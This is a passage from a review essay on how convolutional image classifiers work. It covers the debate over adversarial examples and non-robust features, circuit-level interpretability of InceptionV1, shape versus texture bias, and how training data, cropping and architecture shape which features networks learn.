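So some adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single network. Engstrom and Ilyas's team agree and say they never claimed otherwise. They claim that useful non-robust features also exist, so removing the quirks would not eliminate adversarial examples. They also note that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer to other networks, and that a network trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary images. Both results fit their explanation of why other adversarial examples transfer.

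However, Nakkiran's first column qualifies one of their arguments. With this limit on the changes, the new network followed the visible animal more often than the faint patterns, even with the standard pictures. With another limit, it followed the faint patterns more often, at 33.2% against 27.3% for the visible animal. Which kind of pattern the network follows more often therefore depends on how the researcher alters the pictures.

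Adversarial examples can also arise when the images contain no non-robust features. Nakkiran trained a network to separate nearly black pictures from nearly white ones, with about 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule based on brightness would still classify the pictures correctly if every pixel value changed by 0.9. But after the network had learned almost all the training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 could reverse nearly all its answers on new pictures. Stopping the training early prevented this, so the cause was overfitting, or learning details peculiar to the training set.

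He also calls the definition of a non-robust feature empty, because any robust feature has a non-robust twin that gives the same values on real photographs and differs only on altered ones. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their formulas allow useful visible features to combine with useless fragile ones, but answer that their experiments rule this out as an explanation of the results. In the fixed scheme, only the useless part would change, and the new network would learn to match the useful part with the wrong labels.

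### Other ways of training

A pattern that helps a network match labels may be of little use for anything else. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested this with three methods that learn without labels:

- contrastive learning, which gives similar features to different versions of the same picture
- masked image modelling, which fills in missing patches
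- diffusion, which removes added noise.

The researchers used pictures rebuilt from a network's features rather than the relabelled pictures. After each training method, they trained a simple classifier on the resulting features and divided its accuracy on ordinary photographs by the accuracy achieved with the original training pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the methods was 0.791 for the robust pictures and 0.307 for the non-robust ones.

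Adversarial examples also transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when they had the same design. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training, not "real" features.

Their results support the first part of this claim better than the second. The non-robust pictures came from a network trained with labels, so they contain patterns suited to that training. Li and colleagues also made pictures with the three other methods, and these too worked best with the method that had produced them. But Ilyas and colleagues call a pattern "useful" if it predicts the category, and a pattern can do that even if it doesn't help with another task. A network learning to fill in patches may not learn a faint pattern that makes little difference to the pixels, even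 if that pattern is a good clue to the animal.

The study casts more doubt on the claim about robustness. Under a stronger attack that could change each colour value by up to about 1.6% of its range, networks trained on rebuilt "robust" pictures reached 12% to 13% accuracy at best when trained with labels, and close to zero with contrastive learning. Choosing the right training pictures evidently protects a network much less than adversarial training does.

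### Features that share the same units

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) instead look for the cause in how a network stores its features. A network can represent more features than it has units in a layer. ResNet-18, for example, has to separate ImageNet's 1,000 categories using 512 numbers. Each feature then corresponds to a combination of units, or a direction, and the directions overlap. This arrangement is called superposition.

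If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with each direction scaled to length 1, a later layer that looks for feature j receives

aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ × (vⱼ · vᵢ) over all other features

The dot product vⱼ · vᵢ measures how much the directions of two features overlap, and is zero when they are at right angles. Suppose "cat" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features. An ordinary photograph of a dog may activate only one or two of these, which adds little to the "cat" activation. An attacker who raises all 50 by 0.2 adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 to it without adding any evidence of a cat.

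Stevinson and colleagues tested this in small artificial networks where they could calculate the most effective attack. The attacks found by the usual step-by-step method closely matched it, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random changes scored about 0. As the arrangement of features in different networks became more similar, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. They also found the predicted structure in image classifiers, but these were vision transformers, most with a deliberately narrow layer before the output, so this is only indirect evidence about CNNs.

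*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) adds that networks can learn to suppress small unwanted activations. An attacker can defeat this by making many of these activations add up, so that they pass to the next layer.

Despite that title, the superposition explanation can be compatible with the one by Ilyas and colleagues. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, not that every adversarial example depends on it. In their formula, the best attack generally exploits overlaps and also raises the evidence for the target category itself. A new network could therefore learn something true about cats from a picture altered in this way. Overlap alone does not explain why networks trained on such pictures recognise ordinary photographs.

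### Whether people respond to the patterns

If the patterns are a real part of photographs, human vision might register them faintly too. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, using changes that transferred strongly between networks. They also matched the first stage of their models' processing to that of human vision. The changes influenced how people classified the pictures when they had only a short time to look. This is a weaker effect than "fool" in the title suggests, since answers can shift while most people still name the right object. The time limit also matters, because people given longer can examine details and correct a first impression.

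Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, asked people which of two altered pictures looked more like a cat. Because both pictures were altered, a general loss of quality would not favour either one. The question can also reveal very small effects. If people chose the picture altered towards "cat" 55 times out of 100 instead of 50, a large enough experiment would detect it, even if nobody mistook either picture for a cat. The subtle changes did influence people's choices, so people are not wholly insensitive to them. But this is a tendency in a forced comparison, whereas the same kind of change can make a network confidently call an elephant a clock.

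Two other studies tested whether people agree with the labels that networks give to adversarial images, which include television static and collages as well as photographs. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could reliably anticipate the labels. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found only weak agreement, which varied widely between participants and images and fell almost to chance under stricter controls. Much of this agreement seemed to come from people guessing from visible properties such as colour, helped by a short list of possible answers. Many of these images look strange to anyone, so neither study directly tests changes that people do not notice.

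## What is found inside the networks

Most of these experiments compare a network's input pictures with its answers. Researchers can also read every weight in a network, and the value of every unit while it processes a photograph. This lets them look for information about an animal's shape even in a network whose answers depend on the animal's fur.

### From edges to dog heads

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tried to explain the individual units of InceptionV1 and the weights between them. InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, is one of the CNNs that mostly classified images by texture rather than shape in the experiment with the elephant-skin cat. Olah and colleagues call a group of features and the weights that connect them a *circuit*. A feature can be a single unit or a weighted combination of several.

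In a companion article, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, describe what the 1,056 units of the first five layers respond to:

- Layer 1 responds mostly to edges at particular angles and to contrasts of colour.
- Layer 2 includes units that respond to an edge whichever side is darker, even if the edge moves slightly.
- Layer 3 combines short edges into lines, corners and tiny curves.
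- Layer 4 has detectors for longer curves, small circles, eyes, and places where a fine pattern meets a coarse one.
- Layer 5 has detectors for the boundaries of objects, for fur that parts like the hair on a person's head, and, crudely, for very small heads.

The boundary detectors combine several cues. Perhaps the most important is the change from a fine pattern to a coarse one, as when sharp fur appears in front of a blurred lawn. The network is using texture to find contours, so smoothing an animal's fur may also make its outline harder to detect.

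Diagrams by Olah and colleagues show the dog-head circuit starting in layer 5 and continuing through the next three layers. One set of units combines parts such as fur, eyes and a snout into a head facing left, and a mirrored set does the same for a head facing right. At each step, activity in one set reduces activity in the other. Finally, some units take input from both sets and respond to a head facing either way.

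A simplified version shows what the two sets add. Let L be the evidence for a left-facing head and R the evidence for a right-facing one:

head = max(0, L − R) + max(0, R − L)

If a photograph gives L = 5 and R = 1, the result is 4, and its mirror image also gives 4. A jumble of eyes and snouts with L = 3 and R = 3 gives 0. A unit that added up the parts, as a BagNet does, would give 6 in all three cases.

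Units for a head with a neck also respond only if the head is on the correct side. Olah and colleagues had not expected training to produce anything so elaborate, because the network could have just detected a jumble of eyes, fur and snout. They add that some parts also influence the later head detectors without passing through the left and right sets.

The circuit is good evidence that a CNN can learn how parts are arranged on the scale of a head, but it doesn't extend to the legs, the tail or the outline of the whole dog. ImageNet's many dog breeds also make dogs' heads unusually useful for classification, so networks may not have a similar circuit for other animals.

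### A unit for cat faces and car fronts

Many units are harder to describe. One unit in a later layer of InceptionV1, labelled 4e:55, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues checked whether these had something in common, such as a pair of round shapes that could be eyes or headlights. The pictures that activated the unit most showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, or shiny car fronts, with no sign of a shared pattern.

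They cite an earlier article about this unit, *Feature Visualization* (2017), which describes a unit that responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies. If it is the same unit, the researchers' description of it changed in three years. *Feature Visualization* concludes that single units may be the wrong place to look for meaning.

Olah and colleagues call units with several unrelated meanings *polysemantic*. These units make circuits hard to trace. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

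The network seems to create some of these mixtures from cleaner features. A car detector in one of its middle layers responds to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several units that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues explain this as superposition, in which features share units. Cars and dogs seldom fill the same part of a photograph, so later layers can usually distinguish them, and the network needs fewer units. Superposition can also make networks easier to fool.

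A unit's response to cats is therefore weak evidence that it represents cats. In a smaller example from the article on early vision, an automatic labelling method linked a layer 5 unit most closely to "cat", but the unit appeared to detect whiskers pointing left.

### What counts as evidence

The most thorough tests in *Zoom In* concern units that detect curves. Olah and colleagues used seven kinds of evidence:

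- When they adjusted a picture to raise a unit's response as far as possible, the picture filled with curves.
- The ImageNet photographs that produced the strongest responses contained curves at the expected angle.
- Artificial curves produced a response only near that angle, and straight lines and sharp corners never produced a strong one.
- As they rotated a photograph, the unit's response faded and the unit for the next angle took over.
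- The unit's incoming weights were themselves laid out along a curve, with positive weights for shorter curves that fitted it and negative weights for those at opposing angles.
- Later units that used the curve detectors responded to things made of curves, such as circles and spirals.
- When they set the weights by hand, following their own explanation, the new units behaved much like the originals.

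The handwritten weights are the most convincing evidence on the list, because weights based on a mistaken explanation would be unlikely to produce units that behave like the originals. Still, Olah and colleagues don't rule out that some rare picture without a curve also activates the units.

The evidence for dog-head detectors is weaker. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a set of slides for a 2020 workshop, Olah asks whether a unit that responds to photographs of dog heads might really detect snouts, or a kind of fur found only on heads. He answers with a picture made to activate the unit, which shows a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as in a head. The picture is evidence against the unit detecting fur alone, but it doesn't show how strongly the unit would respond to the same parts in the wrong places.

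The slides also report that removing the detector for right-facing heads with necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. This result is more useful than another description of the unit because it connects the unit to the network's answers. However, the slides don't give the number of errors or compare them with the effect of removing another unit.

Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 units "quite well", with the best coverage in the early layers. The remaining units may follow less regular rules. A catalogue of the understood units can show what the network has learned, but it's a poor guide to what most of its units do.

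### Pictures made to excite a unit

Several of these arguments depend on *feature visualisation*, in which a program starts from noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise a unit's response. This resembles an adversarial attack, but with no limit on how much the picture can change.

One picture may show only part of what a unit responds to. According to *Feature Visualization*, the method generally produces a single extreme example, whereas a search through real photographs can find examples that excite the unit strongly, moderately or hardly at all. A dog detector should respond to close-ups of faces as well as to whole animals seen from the side, but a single picture may show only one of them. Olah and colleagues say they use these pictures like variable names in a computer program, which are easier to remember than numbers but don't fully describe what they stand for.

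In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network processes such a picture in the same way as a photograph. They made a picture for each category in the last layer of InceptionV1, then compared how strongly the picture and real photographs activated the units of every earlier layer. If the picture made for "cat" contains the features the network uses to recognize cats in photographs, both should activate many of the same units.

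For each layer, they calculated three average correlations: *s* between photographs of the same category, *d* between photographs of different categories, and *v* between the made-up pictures and photographs of their category. They then rescaled the result:

similarity = (v − d) / (s − d)

A score of 1 means that the picture for "cat" resembles a photograph of a cat as much as two photographs of cats resemble each other. A score of 0 means that it resembles a photograph of a cat no more than a photograph of a pizza does. If s = 0.6, d = 0.2 and v = 0.3, the score is 0.25.

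The scores were close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network and rose in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a picture might reasonably differ from photographs in its simplest features, but the low scores continued into layers that are supposed to detect parts of objects. The researchers also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that the visualisations show almost anything, such as the Mona Lisa, with little or no change in how the network classifies photographs.

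They conclude that feature visualisation "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". The experiment supports a narrower claim, because it covered pictures made for the final categories and didn't directly test those made for curve detectors or for the units in the dog-head circuit. A picture can also correctly show that snouts excite a unit while activating earlier layers in an unusual way, for instance because it repeats the snout many times in strange colours.

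Geirhos and colleagues also prove that nobody can be sure how a unit responds to other inputs from its highest and lowest responses alone, without knowing much more about the unit. A visualisation finds the input that produces the highest response. Two units could both give their highest response, 1, to a certain picture of a cat and their lowest, 0, to a certain patch of noise, but on an ordinary photograph of a cat one could give 0.9 and the other 0.1. The proof doesn't show how often visualisations mislead in practice. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses and testing those hypotheses in other ways.

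### Shape in networks that answer by texture

Another approach is to test what information can be extracted from a layer, without explaining its units. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, did this with the pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. They kept the weights of an AlexNet and a ResNet-50 fixed and recorded each layer's values for every picture. They then trained one classifier to name the shape from these values and another to name the texture. Each classifier could only multiply the values by weights and add them up. With 16 categories, random guessing is right 6.25% of the time.

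The table compares the classifiers, working from the last convolutional layer, with the networks' own answers to the same kind of picture.

| Network | Category | Network's own answers | Classifier trained on the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Shape | 19.3% | 77.9% |
| AlexNet | Texture | 32.1% | 65.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Shape | 16.3% | 66.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Texture | 41.1% | 80.9% |

AlexNet named the shape in fewer than one picture in five, yet the shape could be recovered from its last convolutional layer in nearly four out of five. Shape was easier to recover from that layer than texture. Accuracy for shape fell in AlexNet's remaining layers. In ResNet-50, it fell after the step that averages each feature over all positions, as one would expect if some of the shape information lay in where the features were.

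Hermann and colleagues conclude that the last stages of these networks remove information about shape. But the difference between the columns exaggerates how much shape information goes unused. A network can give only one answer per picture, so naming the texture prevents it from naming the shape, while the two classifiers didn't compete. The classifiers were also trained on this strange kind of picture, which the networks had never seen. For both reasons, texture scores rose too, to about twice the networks' own. Shape scores rose about fourfold, and this larger increase is the better evidence that the networks use shape less than texture in their answers.

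Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, tried to estimate how many units in a layer encode shape and how many encode texture. They repainted photographs in five textures, then paired pictures that shared either a shape (the same photograph in two textures) or a texture (photographs of different objects in the same texture). For each of the 2,048 units in ResNet-50's last stage, they calculated the correlation between its responses to the two pictures in a pair. A unit scores highly for shape if it responds in the same way to a cat painted as wood and the same cat painted as wool. They then used a formula to convert the total correlations into estimated numbers of units.

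| Network | Units for shape | Units for texture |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 276 | 841 |
| ResNet-50 | 349 | 692 |
| ResNet-152 | 371 | 661 |
| ResNet-50, trained only on repainted photographs | 536 | 477 |

The order of the networks is plausible, but the numbers are hard to believe. BagNet-9 can't detect an outline, yet the method assigns it 276 units for shape, only 73 fewer than ResNet-50. Besides an outline, two repainted copies of a photograph share short contours and patches of light and dark, which probably account for much of the "shape" total.

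In their other test, which required more detail, Islam and colleagues trained a small three-layer network to mark which pixels belonged to an object, using only the last features of a ResNet-50 with fixed weights. In a separate version, the small network also had to give the category of each pixel. The score is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover, averaged over categories, where 100 is perfect.

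| How ResNet-50 was prepared | Object or background | Category of each pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, kept fixed | 58.0 | 6.0 |
| Trained on ImageNet, kept fixed | 79.8 | 61.6 |
| Trained for this task along with the small network | 82.2 | 68.1 |

Training on ImageNet never requires a network to mark an outline, but the features it produced were almost as useful for that task as features trained specifically for it. The small network that used these features can do a good deal on its own, since it scored 58.0 even with random features. When the small network had only one layer, it scored 70.6 with the ImageNet features and 80.2 with the specially trained ones. The ImageNet features therefore contained the outline, but recovering part of it took extra processing.

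The scores fell sharply on repainted photographs, to 45.7 for the object and 8.5 for each pixel's category. The unfamiliar style may explain some of the drop. Repainting also covers the object and its background with the same texture, which removes the contrast that InceptionV1's boundary detectors use. The outline researchers can recover from an ordinary photograph may therefore depend partly on texture.

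### Information that is present and information that is used

A network can contain information that hardly affects its answers. Suppose its last layer has just two numbers, *s* for shape and *t* for texture, each +1 for a cat and −1 for an elephant. The network calculates

cat score = 0.1s + t

For a cat with elephant skin, s = +1 and t = −1, so the score is −0.9 and the network classifies the image as an elephant. A classifier trained to predict the shape from this layer would put all its weight on *s* and be right every time. This would show that the layer contains the shape, but the texture would still determine the network's output.

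Testing whether the network uses the information requires changing *s* and checking whether the answer changes. Islam and colleagues came closer to this by discarding most of the units in the last stage and training the small outline-marking network on the rest. Keeping the units most specific to texture worked better than keeping those most specific to shape in an ordinary ResNet-50, but the reverse was true in a network trained on repainted photographs. However, this measures how useful the units are to a new network, and the original network might weight them differently. Olah's removal of the right-facing head detector tests use more directly, though in much less detail.

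de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, take the decoding studies to mean that the networks represent both cues and that the texture bias arises mainly in the final decision. This fits AlexNet well. In ResNet-50, texture was already easier to recover than shape before the final averaging step, so the earlier layers probably contribute to the bias too.

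### Do networks represent textures as people do?

In their own experiment, De Paolis and colleagues tested whether a CNN that relies on texture represents it as humans do. They used 5,640 pictures of textures, sorted into 47 classes by words people had chosen for them, such as "striped", "blotchy" and "woven". They described each picture by its Gram matrices, which ignore position. A program then sorted the pictures into 47 groups by the similarity of these matrices, without using the human labels. They repeated this for five layers in each of 12 CNNs trained on ImageNet.

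The match between the program's groups and the human classes is measured in bits. Picking out one of 47 equally common classes takes log₂ 47, or about 5.5 bits. The best match was about 2.7 bits, roughly equivalent to narrowing 47 classes down to seven. The match generally improved in deeper layers.

The researchers compared these results with Brain-Score, a set of tests of how well a network predicts primates' brain activity and behaviour when they recognise objects. Networks with higher Brain-Scores did not match the human texture classes better. The correlation with the overall score was −0.13, and none of the seven correlations they calculated was statistically significant.

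This is weak evidence that the two kinds of similarity are unrelated. With 12 networks, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.58 to reach significance, and ten of the 12 come from three families of designs. The shortfall in bits is also hard to interpret. A striped cloth may also be woven, and a program that grouped it with other woven things would lose points for a reasonable choice. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that "texture" means the same thing for people and networks. Features that separate a tabby's coat from a fox's may not match the qualities people notice in fur.

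### Pictures that match for the network only

In 2023, Jenelle Feather and colleagues compared networks with people more directly, using images called *model metamers*. People cannot recognise these images, but each one produces the same values in a layer of the network as a photograph does. To make one, a program records the layer's values for the photograph, then adjusts a noise image until its values match.

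ResNet-50 reduces a whole photograph to 2,048 numbers before computing its final scores, so many different images must produce nearly the same values in that late layer. Images that match in this way are called metamers. Human vision discards information too, and physically different mixtures of coloured light can look identical to people. If a network discarded the same information as human vision, a metamer of a cat photograph would still look like a cat. Adversarial examples show the opposite mismatch, in which a network classifies two images differently although they look nearly the same to people.

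Metamers made from noise are very unlike photographs, so they have a similar limitation to feature visualisations. They show that an image can produce the same values in a layer as a cat photograph without being recognisable as a cat, but the layer may still work well on nearly every real photograph of a cat.

Other researchers have compared which pictures people and networks treat as similar. In 2025, Florian Mahner and colleagues broke these similarities down into separate dimensions. They found that a network's dimensions mostly reflected visual properties, while people's depended more on meaning. For example, a person might group a cat with a goldfish because both are pets, while a network might group it with a fur hat. The same year, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues brought vision models closer to human judgements of similarity by training them to match such judgements. Because the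 improvement came from human data, it does not show that networks learn to organise images as people do from photographs alone.

### Whether networks converge

Differences of this kind bear on a broader claim by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, who proposed in 2024 that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if they learn from different kinds of data. The researchers compared networks by checking whether items with similar representations in one network also had similar representations in another.

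Olah and colleagues had made a related suggestion, that the same individual features and circuits recur in different networks. They found curve detectors, and detectors for a fine pattern beside a coarse one, in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG-19 and a ResNet. Some low-level features also appeared in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects. The researchers call this evidence anecdotal and don't claim to have shown that whole circuits recur.

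Two detectors can respond similarly without detecting the same feature. A detector for dog fur and a detector for a dog's body would respond to many of the same photographs, because the fur and the body usually appear together. Similarly, two whole networks could each place all the cats close together and all the dogs close together, one by their coats and the other by their faces. On ordinary photographs they would appear to have learned the same features, but they would respond differently to an image of a cat with elephant skin.

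## Why training settles on these features

A cat's coat and face usually appear together, so a network could lower its training error by learning either. Which one it learns may depend on the photographs, the network's design or the way training adjusts the weights. Researchers have tested these explanations by changing one factor and retraining the network.

### Photographs with unreliable textures

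Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434, and called the result Stylized-ImageNet. One tabby might have the brushstrokes of a seascape and the next those of a portrait, so the surface is almost useless for identifying the category, while the larger contours mostly survive. They used a different repainting method from the one that produced the elephant-skin cat, so a network could not do well on the conflict test just by getting used to one method.

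Training on these pictures raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The table shows top-5 accuracy for ResNet-50 and the BagNets, which classify from small patches alone.

| Network | ImageNet training, ImageNet test | ImageNet training, repainted test | Repainted training, repainted test | Repainted training, ImageNet test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
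| BagNet-33 | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 80.3% | 2.5% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
| BagNet-9 | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

BagNet-9 reached 70.0% on ordinary photographs but only 10.0% on repainted ones, so repainting removed most of the fine texture it had used. BagNet-33, which uses patches covering about 2% of the picture, still reached 48.9% on the repainted photographs. Patches of that size are therefore often enough, and a network can do fairly well by learning local shape without the whole outline. This fits the finding by Doshi and colleagues that training on repainted photographs barely improved ResNet-50's score on visual anagrams.

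Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the texture bias comes from ImageNet, not from the design of CNNs. Their experiment shows that CNNs can learn to rely on shape, but not that their design favours neither shape nor texture, because the textures in the repainted pictures were no help in identifying the objects. The 82.6% on ordinary photographs also needs qualifying, because the networks started from weights already trained on ImageNet.

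### Cropping and other alterations

Hermann and colleagues tested whether shape is harder than texture for CNNs to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images whose shape and texture conflicted, using shape as the label in one version and texture in the other. The fairest comparison used large letters built from small copies of another letter, such as an H made of Fs, so that the shape (the large letter) and the texture (the small ones) differed only in scale. Both networks learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet learned the large letters with less data and training time.

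If shape is no harder to learn, something in ordinary ImageNet training must favour texture. Hermann and colleagues suspected random cropping. In standard training, a program cuts out a random rectangle covering between 8% and 100% of each photograph's area and enlarges it for the network. A square with 8% of the area is 28% as wide as the photograph, so it might show a cat's flank and one ear. Cropping preserves the fur's texture much better than the cat's outline. When the researchers used a fixed central crop instead, shape bias rose in all four networks they tested.

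| Network | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, central crop | Accuracy, random crops | Accuracy, central crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| VGG-16 | 11.2% | 15.8% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% | 76.6% | 70.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% | 80.3% | 77.3% |

Cropping is only part of the cause, because all four networks still classified by texture most of the time. Hermann and colleagues then added other random changes to ResNet-50's training pictures. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it. The last column gives accuracy on a collection of drawings of the ImageNet categories.

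| Training | Shape bias | Shape named | Texture named | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on drawings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the area | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
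| Alterations applied more often | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Training three times as long | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

The final network named the shape more than three times as often as the first, so its higher score does not come only from failing to recognise textures. It was also 5.5 percentage points less accurate on ordinary photographs. Most of the gain on drawings came from the first step, colour distortion, which raised shape bias by only six points.

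ImageNet's labels might also encourage texture bias, since they include so many breeds. To check this, Hermann and colleagues used training methods that need no labels. One of them, SimCLR, trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of the same photograph. A ResNet-50 trained this way had a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 40.4% for one trained with labels and the same alterations. The alterations evidently mattered more than the labels. However, the comparison still involved some labels, because every network needed a final classifier trained on ImageNet's categories before it could be tested.

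### Imitating the development of infant vision

Newborn babies see a blurred world with little contrast or colour, and their vision improves over many years. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on pictures that gained sharpness, contrast and colour on a similar schedule, based on human vision from birth to age 25. All the test pictures were sharp and in full colour.

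Blur and fading colours imitate two of the limits. For contrast, a program splits each picture into waves of different widths and deletes those with too little power. The threshold at age t, in months, is

threshold = power of the strongest wave × β × (1 − C) / (t/λ, or 1 if that is larger)

Here C is contrast sensitivity at that age, from 0 to 1, and β and λ are settings the researchers chose. If β is 0.0001 and C is 0 at birth, the program deletes every wave with less than one ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power. If C has reached 0.5 by 200 months and λ is 100, the threshold falls to a quarter of that. The narrow waves that make up fur are usually weak, so the early pictures keep the large forms but lose much of the fur.

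Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ecoset, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories. With ordinary training, the network had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. One version of the schedule raised shape bias to 70% and accuracy to 65.0%. Another reached a shape bias of 83% but lost 4.3 points of accuracy, and a third reached 90%. Lu and colleagues call this the strongest reported reliance on shape, although image generators used as classifiers had already matched people on the same test.

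The first version avoided the loss of accuracy that Hermann and colleagues found. However, the researchers picked all three versions by trying many settings on a smaller collection and comparing the resulting shape bias and accuracy. The scores may therefore partly reflect settings that suit this particular test.

Lu and colleagues also trained networks with only some of the three limits. Limiting contrast alone gave a shape bias of 73%, close to the 85% with all three, while blur alone gave only 41%. When they shuffled the ages, the network saw the same range of picture quality but ended up with a lower shape bias, so the schedule does more than add variety to the training pictures.

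Another of their tests used scenes whose parts form a hidden shape, as clouds can form a face. The version with the highest shape bias still found only 36.2% of the shapes, compared with 8.7% after ordinary training and 14.3% after training on repainted photographs. This test gives better evidence than the conflict test that this version combines distant parts of an image.

### Filters, pooling and sparse activity

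Kayyam attributes the texture bias to small filters and pooling, but Hermann and colleagues found that replacing the filters made little difference. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 23.2%, compared with 20.2% for a version that used attention over small neighbourhoods instead of convolution. This is evidence that convolution itself is not the cause, but locality could still be, because this kind of attention is also local.

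They also tested three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system, which scored 14.9%, 20.3% and 36.7%. The highest-scoring network had recurrent connections, which process the same information repeatedly. This slightly supports Kayyam's suggestion that such connections would help.

Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, dilated the pooling in ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50. An ordinary pooling unit might take the largest of three neighbouring values in a row. With a dilation of 2, it uses every second value, so its three values span five positions. They kept all the network's weights except those of the final classifier, which they retrained for each collection. They also tested an existing network that had been trained with dilated filters.

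The second column below shows how similar the pictures in each collection are to the originals after a program smooths away their fine detail, where 1 means identical. Sawada and colleagues use this similarity to measure how much the pictures depend on shape.

| Pictures | Similarity after smoothing | Standard network | Dilated pooling | Dilated filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.999 | 54.5% | 53.6% | 57.6% |
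| Silhouettes | 0.989 | 92.9% | 93.4% | 95.0% |
| Anime faces | 0.821 | 70.8% | 69.2% | 75.1% |
| Traffic signs | 0.810 | 84.7% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| Textures | 0.709 | 46.6% | 42.9% | 46.8% |
| Dog breeds | 0.699 | 71.5% | 58.7% | 45.0% |

Sawada and colleagues conclude that dilated pooling produces a shape bias, but they did not run a conflict test. The gains were small, and accuracy fell on sketches, the pictures with the highest score for shape. The loss of 12.8 points on dog breeds could mean that the network used texture less, or that later layers, whose weights were suited to ordinary pooling, no longer worked as well.

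The dilated filters don't have this second problem, and they improved results on all the shape-heavy collections while lowering the score on dog breeds by 26.5 points. This is better evidence that a wider reach favours shape over fine detail. However, the dog photographs come from ImageNet, so the drop also depends on how well each network learned those breeds in its original training.

Reducing the number of active units has had mixed results. It helped Kayyam's CNN with squares and circles but not with textured digits and clothes. In the tests by Doshi and colleagues, it raised shape bias but had little effect on the anagram score.

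### Learning the simplest cue first

Training itself may favour some cues, regardless of the photographs or the network's design. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, using artificial data for which they could define simplicity exactly. In a small version of their set-up, two numbers describe each animal, and the label y is +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog.

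| Animal | y | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Cat B | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Dog A | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Dog B | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Either number alone is enough to tell every cat from every dog. The first needs one dividing line, at 0, while the second needs two, at −0.5 and 0.5, because the cats lie on both sides of the dogs. Shah and colleagues call a feature simpler if it needs fewer dividing lines.

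At the start of training, the correction to each weight depends roughly on the average of y times the number it multiplies:

- first number: (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1
- second number: (1 − 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.

The network therefore begins by using the first number, while the two cats cancel each other out in the second. Soon the first number alone gives the right answer for every animal. The error is then close to zero, so training barely changes the other weights. Shah and colleagues prove a version of this result for networks with one hidden layer. When most of the d inputs are noise, the weights on the simple feature end up roughly √d times as large as those on the complex one.

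Researchers tested larger networks by shuffling features among the examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the complex features had no effect, even when there were 249 of them and only one simple feature. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the simple one was missing.

The networks preferred simple features even when this reduced their accuracy. In one experiment, the simple feature was right 95% of the time and each complex feature was right 100% of the time. The networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new examples.

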